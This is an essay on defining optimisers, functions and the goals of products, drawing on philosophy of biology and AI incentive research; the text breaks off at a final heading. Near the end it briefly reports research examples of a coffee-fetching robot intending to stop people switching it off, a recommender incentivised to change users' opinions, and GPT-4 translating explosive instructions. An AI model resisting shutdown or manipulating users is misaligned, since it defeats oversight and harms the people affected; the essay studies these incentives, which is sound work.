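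The commenter proposes averaging over all the worlds Alice might be in. When people have this much evidence that a button creates paintings, it usually does. If it does so in 99 cases out of 100 and destroys paintings in the other one, each press creates 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 paintings on average, so Alice counts as wanting paintings. The same averaging also works for the Go player. If a master stands ready to step in at only one game in 10,000, a side whose player vanishes wins about 0.01% of the time, compared with 60% if the player stays, so D is again about +0.60.

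Averaging requires a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible worlds before any evidence comes in, and we have to decide whose prior to use. If we use one prior for every agent, anyone who starts from different assumptions will look silly. Suppose a man carries an umbrella only when his horoscope mentions water. By our probabilities, his umbrella keeps him no drier than one carried on random days, so we would conclude that he isn't trying very hard to stay dry, even though he is doing his best by his own probabilities. We could instead use the agent's own prior, but then we would have to find out how the agent divides up and understands the world. The commenter calls this *ontology identification* and considers it the central problem, though he warns that his knowledge of the research is a year old.

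*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes an approach that attributes goals and beliefs together. A system is an "as-if agent" if its effects on its surroundings are roughly the decisions that would be rational for something with certain goals and beliefs. This allows for Alice's mistake, but it adds a second unknown. She may press the button because she wants paintings and thinks it makes them, or because she hates paintings and knows it destroys them. Both explanations fit every press she has made. To decide between them, we would have to tell her the truth and see whether she stops, or find out what she believes in some other way.

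So the commenter's reply answers Filan's example, but it needs information that the simple test did not require. It also doesn't answer the liver objection, because a working liver raises its owner's income in nearly every world where people need money and livers, so averaging over worlds leaves its score high.

### Sensing, options and a link between them

Another commenter proposed to add conditions that a bottle cap and a liver would fail. On this proposal, an optimiser must have

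- some awareness of the state of a system;
- at least two ways of behaving that affect that system;
- a connection from the awareness to the behaviour that tends to increase some objective function.

The cap fails because it senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver does sense the blood, taking up sugar when the blood has plenty and releasing it when the blood has little, but it would do the same for a rich man and a poor man with the same blood. The proposal therefore lets us say that the liver optimises the state of the blood without saying that it optimises a bank balance, which fits what Filan wanted to say.

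This proposal improves on D by asking what information reaches the system, which D ignores. But it doesn't specify how good a *proxy*, or stand-in, that information has to be. The commenter called blood a very poor proxy for the bank balance, but did not claim that it carries no information about income. People also rely on proxies. Someone who checks an account on a phone sees a number that may be out of date.

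The Go player meets the test because he looks at the board, has many legal moves and chooses among them in a way that tends to produce wins. But "tends to increase" involves another comparison, with what would happen if Filan's moves didn't depend on the position. He would then play terribly, and Shin would step in and probably win. We therefore have to exclude Shin's effect again, either by keeping him from stepping in or by averaging over ordinary games.

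The third condition is also too generous, because it only requires that *some* objective function fit. Suppose a toy shines a red light when it hears a noise and a blue light when it doesn't. It senses, it has two options, and the link between what it senses and which light it shines works perfectly for the objective "red when noisy, blue when quiet". Almost any device with a sensor and a switch will pass the same way. Although bricks no longer qualify, trivial objectives are still allowed, so the proposal still needs a rule about which objectives we may use.

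In other cases the proposal may be too strict. A program that finds the shortest route on a stored map and prints it has no sensors, but it compares routes and picks the best. If we say that it is aware of the map in its memory, then "awareness" covers any use of stored data, and the first condition excludes very few programs.

The commenter also considered bubbles in boiling water, and was content to leave open whether they are optimisers. If we say that a bubble has the option of moving in another direction, it optimises for finding lower pressure; otherwise it isn't an optimiser. He thought that either description might be useful, depending on the circumstances. Filan could not accept this, because he wants the answer to depend on how the system works. The word "option" needs a firmer meaning, and physics alone doesn't supply one, because a chess program that uses no randomness always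 makes the same move in the same position, just as a bubble always goes where the water pushes it. When we say that the program could have moved differently, we usually mean that it examined other moves before choosing one, which a bubble doesn't do.

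## When is a thing the product of an optimiser for a given goal?

The bottle cap and the liver pass the counterfactual test although neither searches for anything, but both come from a process that optimised something. A commenter under Filan's post pointed this out and proposed keeping the test but changing what it tests for. A system would be "downstream from an optimizer" of an objective function to the extent that the function scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. The cap still has a D of 0.88, but it now counts as the product of someone who wanted to keep water in bottles.

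The amendment fits what Filan had written about his liver. He wrote that evolution made it, and that evolution roughly optimised for agents that have many offspring, which is closely related to his having money in the bank. This explains the connection between his liver and his income without treating the liver as a maximiser of his bank balance.

Filan agreed that the commenter's point was important. But the amended test still relies on D, which gives credit to everything a result depends on, including things nobody produced for the sake of that result.

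### Holiday Inns and the earth's crust

Filan's example is the number of Holiday Inns. Suppose there are 1,000. Without the earth's crust there would be no ground to build them on and the number would be 0, so D for the crust is 1,000. D is also 1,000 for natural selection, without which there would be no guests or builders. The amendment therefore makes both of them products of an optimiser of the number of Holiday Inns. The company behind the chain is such an optimiser, because it has been trying to open more hotels since the 1950s, but it did not make the crust. Filan added that the amendment also makes his liver a product of an optimiser of his income, which he thought was wrong too.

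The commenter answered that, to be downstream from an optimiser, a thing must also be *causally* downstream from it, meaning that the optimiser must be one of the thing's causes. The crust and natural selection fail this condition because both are billions of years older than the hotel company. The commenter expected other conditions but did not name them.

The liver also fails the condition, at least as an explanation of why Filan was born with one. The person who tries hardest to raise Filan's income is presumably Filan, and his liver formed before he was born. Evolution caused the liver but did not optimise for his income, and the condition has to require an optimiser for the *same* objective that we used to calculate D. Otherwise any optimiser in a thing's past would satisfy it. But optimisers can keep things as well as make them. If Filan fell ill and paid for treatment so that he could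 go back to work, the healthy state of his liver would be partly the product of an optimiser for his income. This seems right, and it doesn't make his income the reason he was born with a liver.

| Thing | Objective | Does the objective score much higher with it? | Did an optimiser for that objective cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Water stays in the bottle | Yes | Yes, its designer |
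| Filan's liver | Filan's income | Yes | No, apart from any medical care |
| Earth's crust | Number of Holiday Inns | Yes | No |
| Natural selection | Number of Holiday Inns | Yes | No |

The causal condition contains the word "optimiser", so we can apply it only if we can already recognise one. This is easy with caps and hotels, because nobody doubts that designers and companies pursue goals. But the commenter has only given an account of products and hasn't defined an optimiser. A programmer can't tell whether a controller runs a search just from knowing that a training process produced it.

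### The carpenter's beetles

The two conditions together still admit too many cases. Suppose a carpenter makes tables for a living and breeds beetles as a hobby. He wants as many beetles as possible, so he adjusts the warmth and moisture of their cages and keeps notes on what works. The cages stand under his workbench. Whenever he saws, dust falls through the lids and the beetles eat it, but he has never noticed. He has 400 beetles and would have 50 without the sawdust.

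The sawdust has a D of 350 for the number of beetles, and the carpenter, who is an optimiser for that number, caused it. The sawdust therefore meets both conditions, but it is a by-product of making tables, and he would have made just as much of it if he had never owned any beetles.

Requiring that the carpenter make the sawdust *while* he is optimising for beetles doesn't exclude it either. Suppose he saws some planks to build a larger cage. He is now working for the beetles, and the dust from the planks feeds them, but he would happily use a saw that made no dust. The dust is still a by-product, because its effect on the beetles doesn't help to explain why it is there.

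### Functions and lucky effects

Biologists have faced the same problem, because many traits of organisms have benefits they did not evolve to provide. In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams gave the example of a fox walking to a henhouse after heavy snow. The first trip is hard work, but it leaves a path that makes later trips much easier, and the energy saved could decide whether the fox survives the winter. Williams still thought we should not call the fox's paws a device for making paths through snow. They evolved for walking and running, and walking through snow leaves a path whether or not a path is useful. He wanted biologists to call an effect a "function" only when selection had shaped a thing to produce it, and to treat other benefits as lucky effects.

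The philosopher Larry Wright put a similar idea into a formula in his paper *Functions* (1973). The function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A bottle cap is there because it keeps water in, and it keeps water in as a result of being there. The sawdust feeds the beetles, but it is not there *because* it feeds them.

Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that Wright's "because" covers more than Wright intended. In one of his examples, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would otherwise have repaired it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of the leak. Wright's formula therefore makes this the leak's function, though the leak is only a fault. The commenter's causal condition excludes this case because no optimiser for unconscious scientists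 made or kept the leak. Wright's formula and the causal condition each exclude something that the other admits, so we need both.

### A toy that sorts balls

Elliott Sober's book *The Nature of Selection* (1984) gave philosophers of biology their standard terms for this difference, using his son's toy as an example (quoted in the health care blog Hodges' Model, 2017). The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs, each with smaller holes than the one above. When the child shakes the cylinder, balls of different sizes fall as far as they can, and the smallest end up at the bottom.

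Suppose the smallest balls are all green and none of the others are. Shaking the toy then collects the green balls at the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small ones, because a ball gets through the holes by being small, whatever its colour. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines both terms for living things. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait if individuals that have it do better on average than those that lack it, for whatever reason.

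A single gene often affects several traits, which biologists call *pleiotropy*. *From Toys to Games* uses Sober's toy to explain that such traits evolve together even if only one of them ever helped organisms survive. Knowing which traits became common is therefore not enough to tell which one was useful.

We can separate them by changing one property and leaving the other alone. If we paint a small ball red and a large ball green and shake the toy again, the small red ball reaches the bottom and the large green one doesn't. Similarly, if the beetles couldn't digest sawdust, the carpenter would still make just as much. But if caps of a certain shape let the water out, the factory wouldn't make them. In the counterfactual test, we remove the thing and see what happens to the objective. Here we instead remove the thing's effect on the objective and ask whether the thing would still be there.

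By-products can also look as if somebody had planned them. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin took their famous example from architecture in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). When builders set a dome on round arches, a tapering triangular space is left between each arch and the next. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics of biblical subjects fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had put the arches there to make room for them. In fact anyone who builds a dome in this way gets the spaces, wanted or not. (Architects would call them pendentives, hence the title of *the spandrels of san marco or rather the pendentives*, but biologists have kept the word "spandrel".)

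Gould and Lewontin criticised a habit among biologists of dividing an organism into separate traits and proposing a story about why each one is useful. The habit is risky for anything an optimiser has produced, because an optimiser usually accepts or rejects a whole object. Every part of a successful object has therefore survived selection, including the parts that contributed nothing.

### The three conditions together

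We can now put together the amended test, the commenter's causal condition and Sober's distinction. A thing X is the product of an optimiser for an objective f if it meets three conditions:

- **Effect:** f scores much higher than it would if X were absent or scrambled.
- **Cause:** an optimiser for f made X or kept it.
- **Selection:** the optimiser made or kept X, and not some alternative, because of X's effect on f.

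The alternatives may include having nothing. If a designer thinks of only one kind of cap, and makes it because a capped bottle holds water better than an open one, the designer has still selected the cap for its effect.

| Thing | Objective | Effect | Cause | Selection | Product of an optimiser for that objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Water stays in the bottle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
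| Filan's liver | Filan's income | Yes | No | No | No |
| Filan's liver | Leaving descendants | Yes | Yes, if natural selection is an optimiser | Yes | Yes, on the same assumption |
| Earth's crust | Number of Holiday Inns | Yes | No | No | No |
| Natural selection | Number of Holiday Inns | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sawdust | Number of beetles | Yes | Yes | No | No, it is a by-product |

The table leaves out digestion, which lies somewhere between what the liver does in the body and the number of descendants the organism leaves. This causal chain has many such links, and the three conditions do not determine which of them to call the goal.

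The selection condition decides most of the cases in this table, so we may not need the effect condition. Filan's later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, showed that a real optimiser can fail the counterfactual test if a good enough substitute is available. The same is true of products. Suppose a bottle has a foil seal under its cap, and the foil alone would hold the water just as well. Removing the cap then makes no difference and D is 0, but the designer still chose the cap to keep the water in. A cap that leaks because of a mistake in the drawings also has a low D, though the same designer had the same aim.

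We could therefore drop the effect condition and require only that the optimiser chose the product for an effect it *expected*. On this reading, if someone carves a lucky charm to get rich, the charm is a product of an optimiser for wealth, although it does nothing. But natural selection has no expectations, so a trait counts as its product only if the trait actually helped some earlier organisms. I would keep the effect condition when asking whether a product works, and drop it when asking only where the product came from.

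### Useless parts that selection keeps

The sawdust is a useful by-product, but selection also preserves parts that are useless or even harmful, and computer scientists have measured the harm this can do. A *genetic algorithm* is a search method that imitates natural selection by keeping a population of candidate solutions, copying the better ones more often, swapping sections between pairs of them and making occasional random changes. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested one on a problem so simple that it is obvious which parts of a solution matter.

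Each candidate was a string of 64 ones and zeros, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones earned 8 points and any other block earned nothing, so the best possible string, all ones, scored 64. The researchers called this kind of problem a "Royal Road" because they expected it to suit the genetic algorithm. They thought different strings would complete different blocks, and swapping sections between strings would bring those blocks together.

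They compared it with a much cruder method, *random-mutation hill climbing*, which has only one string. It flips one digit at random, keeps the change unless the score falls, and repeats. Over 200 runs, the hill climber needed an average of 6,179 evaluations of a string to find the best one. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334, nearly ten times as many. (Two other kinds of hill climbing did worse than both, and never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations.)

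Mitchell and colleagues attribute the genetic algorithm's slowness "at least in part" to *hitchhiking*. Suppose one string completes its first block while its second block reads 10110010. Early in a run most strings score 0, so a string with 8 points gets many copies, and every copy carries the four zeros in the second block. The second block can't score until those zeros change, but they soon spread through much of the population. The effect is worst close to the completed block, because neighbouring digits tend to stay together when strings exchange segments.

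In Sober's terms, there is selection for the complete first block and selection of the zeros beside it. The zeros meet the cause condition, since the genetic algorithm is an optimiser for the score and it kept them, but they fail the effect and selection conditions. An observer who saw the same four zeros in almost every string would be wrong to infer that they must be doing something useful.

It is hard to say how much of the slowness comes from hitchhiking. Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised algorithm that knows in advance which blocks it needs. It draws random strings, and whenever one contains a missing block, it saves that block and nothing else, so no zeros can come along. The expected number of evaluations is roughly

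2⁸ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 700.

The real genetic algorithm took almost ninety times as long as the idealised one. But the idealised algorithm has information that no real search has, so its time is a lower limit on what a genetic algorithm would need, and the gap is not due to hitchhiking alone.

Mitchell and colleagues then changed the problem to reduce hitchhiking. They put 24 digits that had no effect on the score between each pair of neighbouring blocks, so that swaps would separate the blocks more often. They also used a population of 2,000 and gave strings a smaller advantage for each improvement, which slowed the spread of any one string. In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly and the population kept examples of all eight blocks throughout. They gave no figures for these runs, and because they made the changes together, we can't tell how much each one helped.

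Hitchhiking can also drive out useful parts. Suppose that most strings have three complete blocks and score 24, and that a fourth block then appears in a string with no other complete block. The fourth block would add 8 points to any string, but this string scores only 8 in total, so it gets few copies and the block may disappear. There is then selection for the block but no selection of it. Sober notes in a footnote that whether a favoured trait spreads depends on which other traits occur with it. The presence or absence of a part is therefore weak evidence of whether it is useful.

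### Is there always a fact about what selection is for?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that biologists cannot use the notion of selection for a trait in the way they want to. If two traits always occur together, he asked, what makes it true that selection was for one and not the other? He thought it had to be either a mind that chose one of the traits on purpose or laws about which traits are better for survival. But nature has no mind, and he thought that there were no such laws. Being large, for example, is not in general better than being small, since many creatures of both kinds are successful.

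Sober replied that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect. If Fodor were right, it would never be true that a trait caused better survival, and biologists would be wrong to say that pests underwent selection for resistance to the insecticide DDT. Sober also noted that Fodor, in discussing the toy, had conceded that a filter with round holes selects marbles for their shape even if every round marble is red, because of how the filter works. Nature contains mechanisms too, so how they work can likewise determine which trait was selected for.

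As for laws, Sober argued that Fodor had left out the environment. Whether it is better to be large depends on the weather, the predators and the animal's other traits, and once we specify these there is often a definite answer. One of Sober's examples is R. A. Fisher's model of the sex ratio. If mating is random and raising a son takes the same resources as raising a daughter, there is selection for producing equal numbers of both and against producing more daughters. Every child has one father and one mother, so when there are fewer males than females, the average male has more children than the average female, and parents who produce sons have more grandchildren.

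In another argument, Fodor compared selection with getting rich. People get rich by inheriting, working hard, robbing others or being lucky, and he argued that these have too little in common for there to be a general theory of getting rich. Sober agreed that cases of selection for a trait may have little in common, but pointed out that a theory can describe several sufficient conditions without finding one thing they all share.

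Sober's reply seems to me to succeed, but it has a price for anyone who wants to use the selection condition.

No single procedure works for finding out what an optimiser selected a thing for. With a bottle cap, we can ask the designer. With a genetic algorithm, we can read the scoring rule and change digits one at a time. With a liver, we need physiology and comparisons between species, and the evidence may be poor even though the question has an answer. Fodor's objection does not affect caps and tables, because he allowed that a mind can select one trait and not another.

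### Things without a history, and things with a new one

The selection condition makes being a product depend on the past, so the cap that formed by accident when plastic melted is not a product of any optimiser, however well it works. This is odd only if we expect the word "product" to describe what a thing can do. Somebody typing at random could, with extreme luck, produce a working chess program. The program would be an optimiser because it would search for good moves, even though no optimiser had selected it for winning. The selection condition is therefore relevant only to whether a thing is a product of an optimiser, not to whether it is an optimiser itself.

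New mutations are harder to classify. The first insect resistant to DDT has its resistance by chance, and nothing has yet selected it. After farmers spray the field, the insect's descendants multiply because they are resistant, so their resistance has been selected. The gene and the chemistry are the same in both, but only the descendants' resistance meets the selection condition. We could avoid this result by counting a trait as soon as it begins to help, but then an accidental cap would qualify the first time someone left it on a bottle because it worked. The cap's staying on the bottle may indeed be the product of an optimiser, since someone chose to leave it there, but its shape is not.

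Sober argued in 1984 that natural selection cannot explain why an individual organism has the traits it has, rather than that same individual having different ones. Similarly, shaking the toy explains why the balls at the bottom are small, but it did not make any ball small. *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson 2013) defends Sober's position against Bence Nanay, whose criticism Helgeson thinks addresses a different claim. If Sober is right, natural selection explains why there are so many working livers in the world, but not why Filan in particular has one. For natural selection, we should then apply the three conditions to a kind of organ in a population, not to a single organ. This difficulty does not arise for a designer who redraws a cap, or for gradient descent, which changes the weights of a single network throughout.

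Things can also acquire new uses. Suppose the carpenter notices his beetles eating the sawdust and starts sweeping it into their cages every evening. The sawdust is still a by-product of making tables, but it is now in the cages because it feeds beetles. Something similar probably happened to feathers, which seem to have kept animals warm or helped them attract mates before any animal used them to fly. What feathers were selected for can therefore depend on which fact we want to explain, such as why they first spread or why birds still have them.

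Uses can disappear as well. Some fish that live in dark caves have the remains of eyes, which their ancestors used for seeing. Selection once favoured sight, but it no longer keeps the remains for that reason. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a trait's function should depend on what has kept it in the population in the *recent* past, which gives the sensible answer that the remains no longer have the function of seeing. But "recent" has no sharp boundary, so a trait whose use is fading will be a borderline case for many generations.

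### Functions without history

Robert Cummins rejected the idea that functions have to explain why a thing is there. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he explains what a whole system can do by what its parts do, and defines a part's function as its contribution to that ability. The heart's function in circulating the blood is to pump, and we can establish this by examining a living body, without knowing about evolution. William Harvey worked out the heart's role in circulation more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

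Cummins's account is attractive here because it gives the accidental cap and the factory cap the same function, and applies to the first resistant insect as easily as to its descendants. It also relies only on how a system works now, which is the kind of fact Filan wanted. He later wrote that his post expresses the view "that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

But Cummins's account lets us choose which ability of which system to explain, and each choice gives the parts new functions. If we want to explain how Filan earns money, his liver has the function of keeping him alive to earn it. If we want to explain how the workshop supports 400 beetles, the sawdust has the function of feeding them. Similarly, the earth's crust has a function in the hotel business. These statements correctly describe dependencies, and an engineer may need them, but they bring back all the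 cases that the causal and selection conditions removed. Cummins could answer that such an analysis is worth giving only when the system is complicated and its parts do much simpler things than the whole. That would make the crust's functions uninteresting, but it would work less well for the liver, which is part of a very complicated system.

The two accounts compete only if "function" must have a single meaning. Wright asks why a thing is there, and Cummins asks what it contributes to the system around it. A programmer with only a controller's finished code can answer Cummins's question by tracing how each part affects the output. To find out what training selected a part for, the programmer would also need to know how training scored the controller and what the score would have been if that part had worked differently.

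## Which intermediate goal does a product serve?

Filan's liver clears toxins from his blood, which keeps him healthy, which lets him work and raises his income. The selection condition rules out income as the liver's goal, because no optimiser for Filan's income gave him a liver. But livers that cleaned the blood also kept their owners healthy and helped them leave descendants. Evolution favoured all three effects together, so the condition doesn't settle which of them is the liver's goal.

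Filan suggested in the comments that "natural subgoals", intermediate results that make sensible targets in their own right, might supply the answer. He saw some hope in the idea because "subgoal" is a computational notion. Suppose a program plans a journey from London to a village in Peru. It might first look for a flight to Lima, comparing flights by price, and then for a bus, comparing buses by departure time. Each search has its own criterion, and anyone with the code could find that criterion. Filan did not develop the idea further or define a natural subgoal.

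Some learning programs have this structure. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes one by Kulkarni and colleagues, who tried it on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The upper level of the program picks a landmark, such as a key or a door, and the lower level earns an internal reward for getting there. When the landmark is a key, the lower level's goal is to reach it, although the key matters only because of what it opens. Nobody divided the problem of having descendants into parts and assigned one to the liver, so for organs we need another way to recognise a subgoal.

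### Mediation and the cost of a description

One commenter proposed using *mediation*. The liver affects Filan's income only through his health, so the commenter thought it better to regard the liver as a health optimiser. In terms of probabilities,

P(income | health, liver) = P(income | health).

Once we know how healthy Filan is, knowing the state of his liver doesn't improve our guess about what he earns.

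Mediation puts the links in order, but it gives us no reason to stop at health. The liver affects health only through the state of the blood, and it affects the blood only through chemical reactions in its cells. If we always prefer the mediating link, we end up with the exact movements of the liver's molecules. The liver then maximises its own physical effects, which is the same trivial objective as the brick's.

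The commenter saw this and added a complexity penalty similar to Oesterheld's. To combine the two ideas, we can use Yudkowsky's message-length criterion and subtract the cost of stating a goal from what it saves in the record of the liver's behaviour. Here are some invented figures, in bits:

| Supposed goal | Saving | Cost for a layman | Net saving for a layman | Cost for a doctor | Net saving for a doctor |
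|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Promote health | 40 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| Clear toxins, make proteins and bile | 80 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 65 |

The layman does best with "promote health", because he would have to learn a lot of biology to understand the detailed description. The detailed description is best for the doctor, who already has the concepts. The commenter expected this difference and suggested measuring complexity relative to our own concepts.

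So the penalty does select a link, but it can select different links for two people looking at the same liver. This doesn't suit Filan, who wants a fact about how the system works. We could make everyone use the same programming language, as Oesterheld suggests, but then the choice of language would decide the outcome. Leaving the decision to whoever knows most doesn't help either, because a chemist who can describe the liver's individual reactions as easily as a doctor can say that it "clears toxins" would push the goal another step back towards the molecules.

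Another commenter applied the idea of compression to the brain as well. Filan's brain makes him write, travel and answer letters. These activities have little in common physically, but many bring in money, so a bank balance is a useful summary of what they achieve. Health is a better summary of what the liver achieves. This explains why it is reasonable to say that Filan's brain pursues an income but odd to say that his liver does. It doesn't settle whether the liver's goal is health or clean blood.

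### The cheetah and the alien cable

Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, points out that natural selection favoured whatever helped cheetahs leave more descendants than their rivals. Speed provided that advantage, but stealth or a different metabolism might have done so instead. We can say that the design was "for speed" only in hindsight, and evolution might produce a quite different solution to a similar problem next time. A breeder of racing dogs, by contrast, decides on speed beforehand and chooses the parents accordingly.

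Toffoli's argument shows that evolution did not have speed as a target in advance, but speed could still have played a part in selection. If faster cheetahs caught more prey and therefore raised more cubs, there was selection for speed, whatever else might have worked. Similarly, our ancestors might have coped with toxins by eating safer food instead of clearing them. So clearing toxins is a subgoal of the route evolution happened to take, and a different lineage might never have had it.

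Toffoli also describes cases in which the smaller goals came first. Early in the history of life, different bacteria formed partnerships that became the complex cells of animals and plants. Each partner had already evolved to suit its own needs, and their separate goals merged by accident into a larger one. A planner, by contrast, starts with a main goal and derives subgoals from it. If some of a body's goals arose through such mergers, we can't assume there was ever a main goal from which someone could have derived them.

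Engineers can write subgoals into an evolutionary search. Toffoli imagines using a genetic algorithm to design a camera. If the scoring rule rewards only working cameras, the search has almost nothing to guide it. The engineer has to reward intermediate steps in a suitable order, and anyone can then read the subgoals in the scoring rule. But an engineer who knows which steps to reward has already done much of the work of designing a camera.

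Sometimes we can recognise a subgoal without seeing any scoring rule. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space, with large electrical currents running through its cables. The cables turn out to be flexible, high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without loss. Any engineer would recognise them as an extremely good way to move electricity from where the aliens generate it to where they use it. The engineer could judge this, and infer that an optimiser had been at work, without knowing what the electricity was for.

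We can judge the cable this way because its unusual features make sense as solutions to one particular problem. The same reasoning seems to favour clearing toxins as the liver's goal. The liver contains enzymes that turn poisonous ammonia into urea, which the kidneys can remove. Nothing about these enzymes is especially suited to earning a salary, and a physiologist could see how well they suit clearing ammonia without knowing whether the animal wanted money or had any young.

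However, this method reveals the nearest goal partly because we can't see the more distant ones. If the aliens collected superconductors for their beauty and ran current through them only to admire the effect, the cables might look the same. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post made the related point that it is hard to tell from what an optimiser does in its present circumstances whether it wants a result for its own sake or as a means to something else.

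### Flies or dark spots?

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar chain in frogs. A frog's eye contains cells that respond to small dark moving things, and the frog snaps its tongue at whatever triggers them. At a pond this is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. The cells' response to the pellet is an error if their function is to detect flies, but if their function is to detect small dark moving spots, they worked correctly and the pellet just happened not to be food.

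Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle this either, because where all the spots are flies, detecting spots and detecting flies lead to the same meals. Sober's distinction between selection *for* and selection *of* helps less here than it did with the balls. The balls' colour did nothing to get them through the holes, but responding to spots helped frogs to catch flies, and catching flies fed them. Both effects contributed to the frogs' success, so there was selection for both. The distinction removes by-products from the list of possible goals, but keeps every effect that contributed to success on it.

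Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the frog uses the signal. The signal is useful to the tongue and stomach only when the thing in front of the frog is food, so she takes the signal to stand for food. Karen Neander prefers the most specific description of what the part itself contributes. The cells respond to spots, but catching a fly also takes a tongue. In one of her examples, a trait in antelopes changes their haemoglobin, which lets them take up more oxygen and so live on higher ground. She considers the trait's own function to be changing the haemoglobin.

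Under Neander's rule, the liver's goals are to clear toxins and make proteins and bile. Staying healthy and earning money don't qualify, because health also requires a heart and lungs, and earning money requires an employer as well. This fits how we assign blame, since we would say Filan's liver had malfunctioned if ammonia built up in his blood because the liver wasn't processing it, but not if he lost his income because his employer went bankrupt.

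The rule also removes the need for a complexity penalty to stop the slide towards molecules. The separate reactions belong to the liver's cells and enzymes, so the liver's own contribution is what these reactions together do for the body. But we have to choose the liver as our unit beforehand. This is easy for an organ with a clear boundary, but it would be much harder for a group of weights in a neural network, which may contribute to many calculations at once.

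### Following the arrows

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* compares the world to a web of events linked by cause and effect. We can usually find terminal value, the value something has for its own sake, in a single event. Instrumental value depends on what an event leads to. Clean blood, good health and the ability to work all lead to Filan's income, so adding up their instrumental values would count that income several times, just as the counterfactual test counted it separately for his liver, heart and lungs.

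Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a more exact version of such a web, called a *causal influence diagram*. It has a node D for an agent's decision, a node U for the agent's utility, and arrows from causes to effects. They ask whether the agent would use its decision to control some variable X. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

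E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

given what the agent observes. The decision itself and its other effects stay as they are, and only X changes to the value that d would have given it. The change then affects the utility through X alone.

To apply this to the liver, we have to treat whether it works or fails as a decision, although it isn't one. Let U be Filan's bank balance, again $30,000 if the liver works and $10,000 if it fails. Suppose the liver works, but Filan has the health he would have had if it had failed. The balance falls to $10,000, so there is an incentive on health. The balance also falls to $10,000 if we instead change the state of his blood or his ability to work in the same way, so the difference is $20,000 at every link.

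Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive on X exactly when one can follow the arrows from D through X to U. This rules out the colour of Filan's stools, which is a side-effect: his liver's bile makes them brown, but their colour has no effect on his balance. It also rules out his employer's generosity, which would raise his balance but which his liver can't influence. Every variable on a path from D to U remains a candidate, and Everitt and colleagues say that their results don't help to compare the strength of different incentives. We also had to choose U ourselves. If we make health the utility instead, income becomes a side-effect.

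This dependence on U is useful when the designer controls U. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks may benefit from changing its users' opinions so that they click more. They suggest rewarding the program for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. No arrow then leads from the changed opinions to the reward, so there is no incentive to change them. A liver has no reward to edit, and the dispute is about what its reward would be.

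*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a closely related definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome going to happen anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get it anyway. But he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

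An agent can also have several reasons that are sufficient only together. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and who wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. They therefore allow a set of outcomes to be intended jointly, as long as no smaller set would do. This refinement also applies to the liver. If a machine cleaned Filan's blood, a failed liver would still be worse than a working one, because he would still need the proteins.

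The refined definition still doesn't single out one goal in a chain of intermediate goals. In another example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, to run the espresso machine and to stop anyone from switching it off first. Ward and colleagues count this as a success, because we normally intend the means to our ends. They show that their definition requires the same pattern of arrows in a causal diagram as the instrumental control incentive.

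They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility. We fix an outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been going there to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places changed course.

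This test can separate the links in the liver's chain. Suppose an aunt guarantees Filan $30,000 a year. He may stop working, but his liver carries on as before. Now suppose a machine removes ammonia from his blood before it reaches the liver. The liver then makes less urea. By this test, Filan's goal therefore seems to be earning money and his liver's goal seems to be clearing toxins, which is the result most people would want.

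However, a water filter also collects less dirt when the water is already clean. Ward and colleagues accept that their test may attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. Strictly, they compare the agent's *policy*, the rule that connects what it observes with what it does. The liver always makes less urea when it receives less ammonia, so its rule is the same with and without the machine. On this reading, neither the liver nor the filter intends anything. The coffee robot, by contrast, would adopt a new policy if someone had already brought the beans.

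Changing one outcome without changing anything else can also be difficult. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. It seems more likely that the extra sentence drew the model's attention to what the text was about.

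### Doorways

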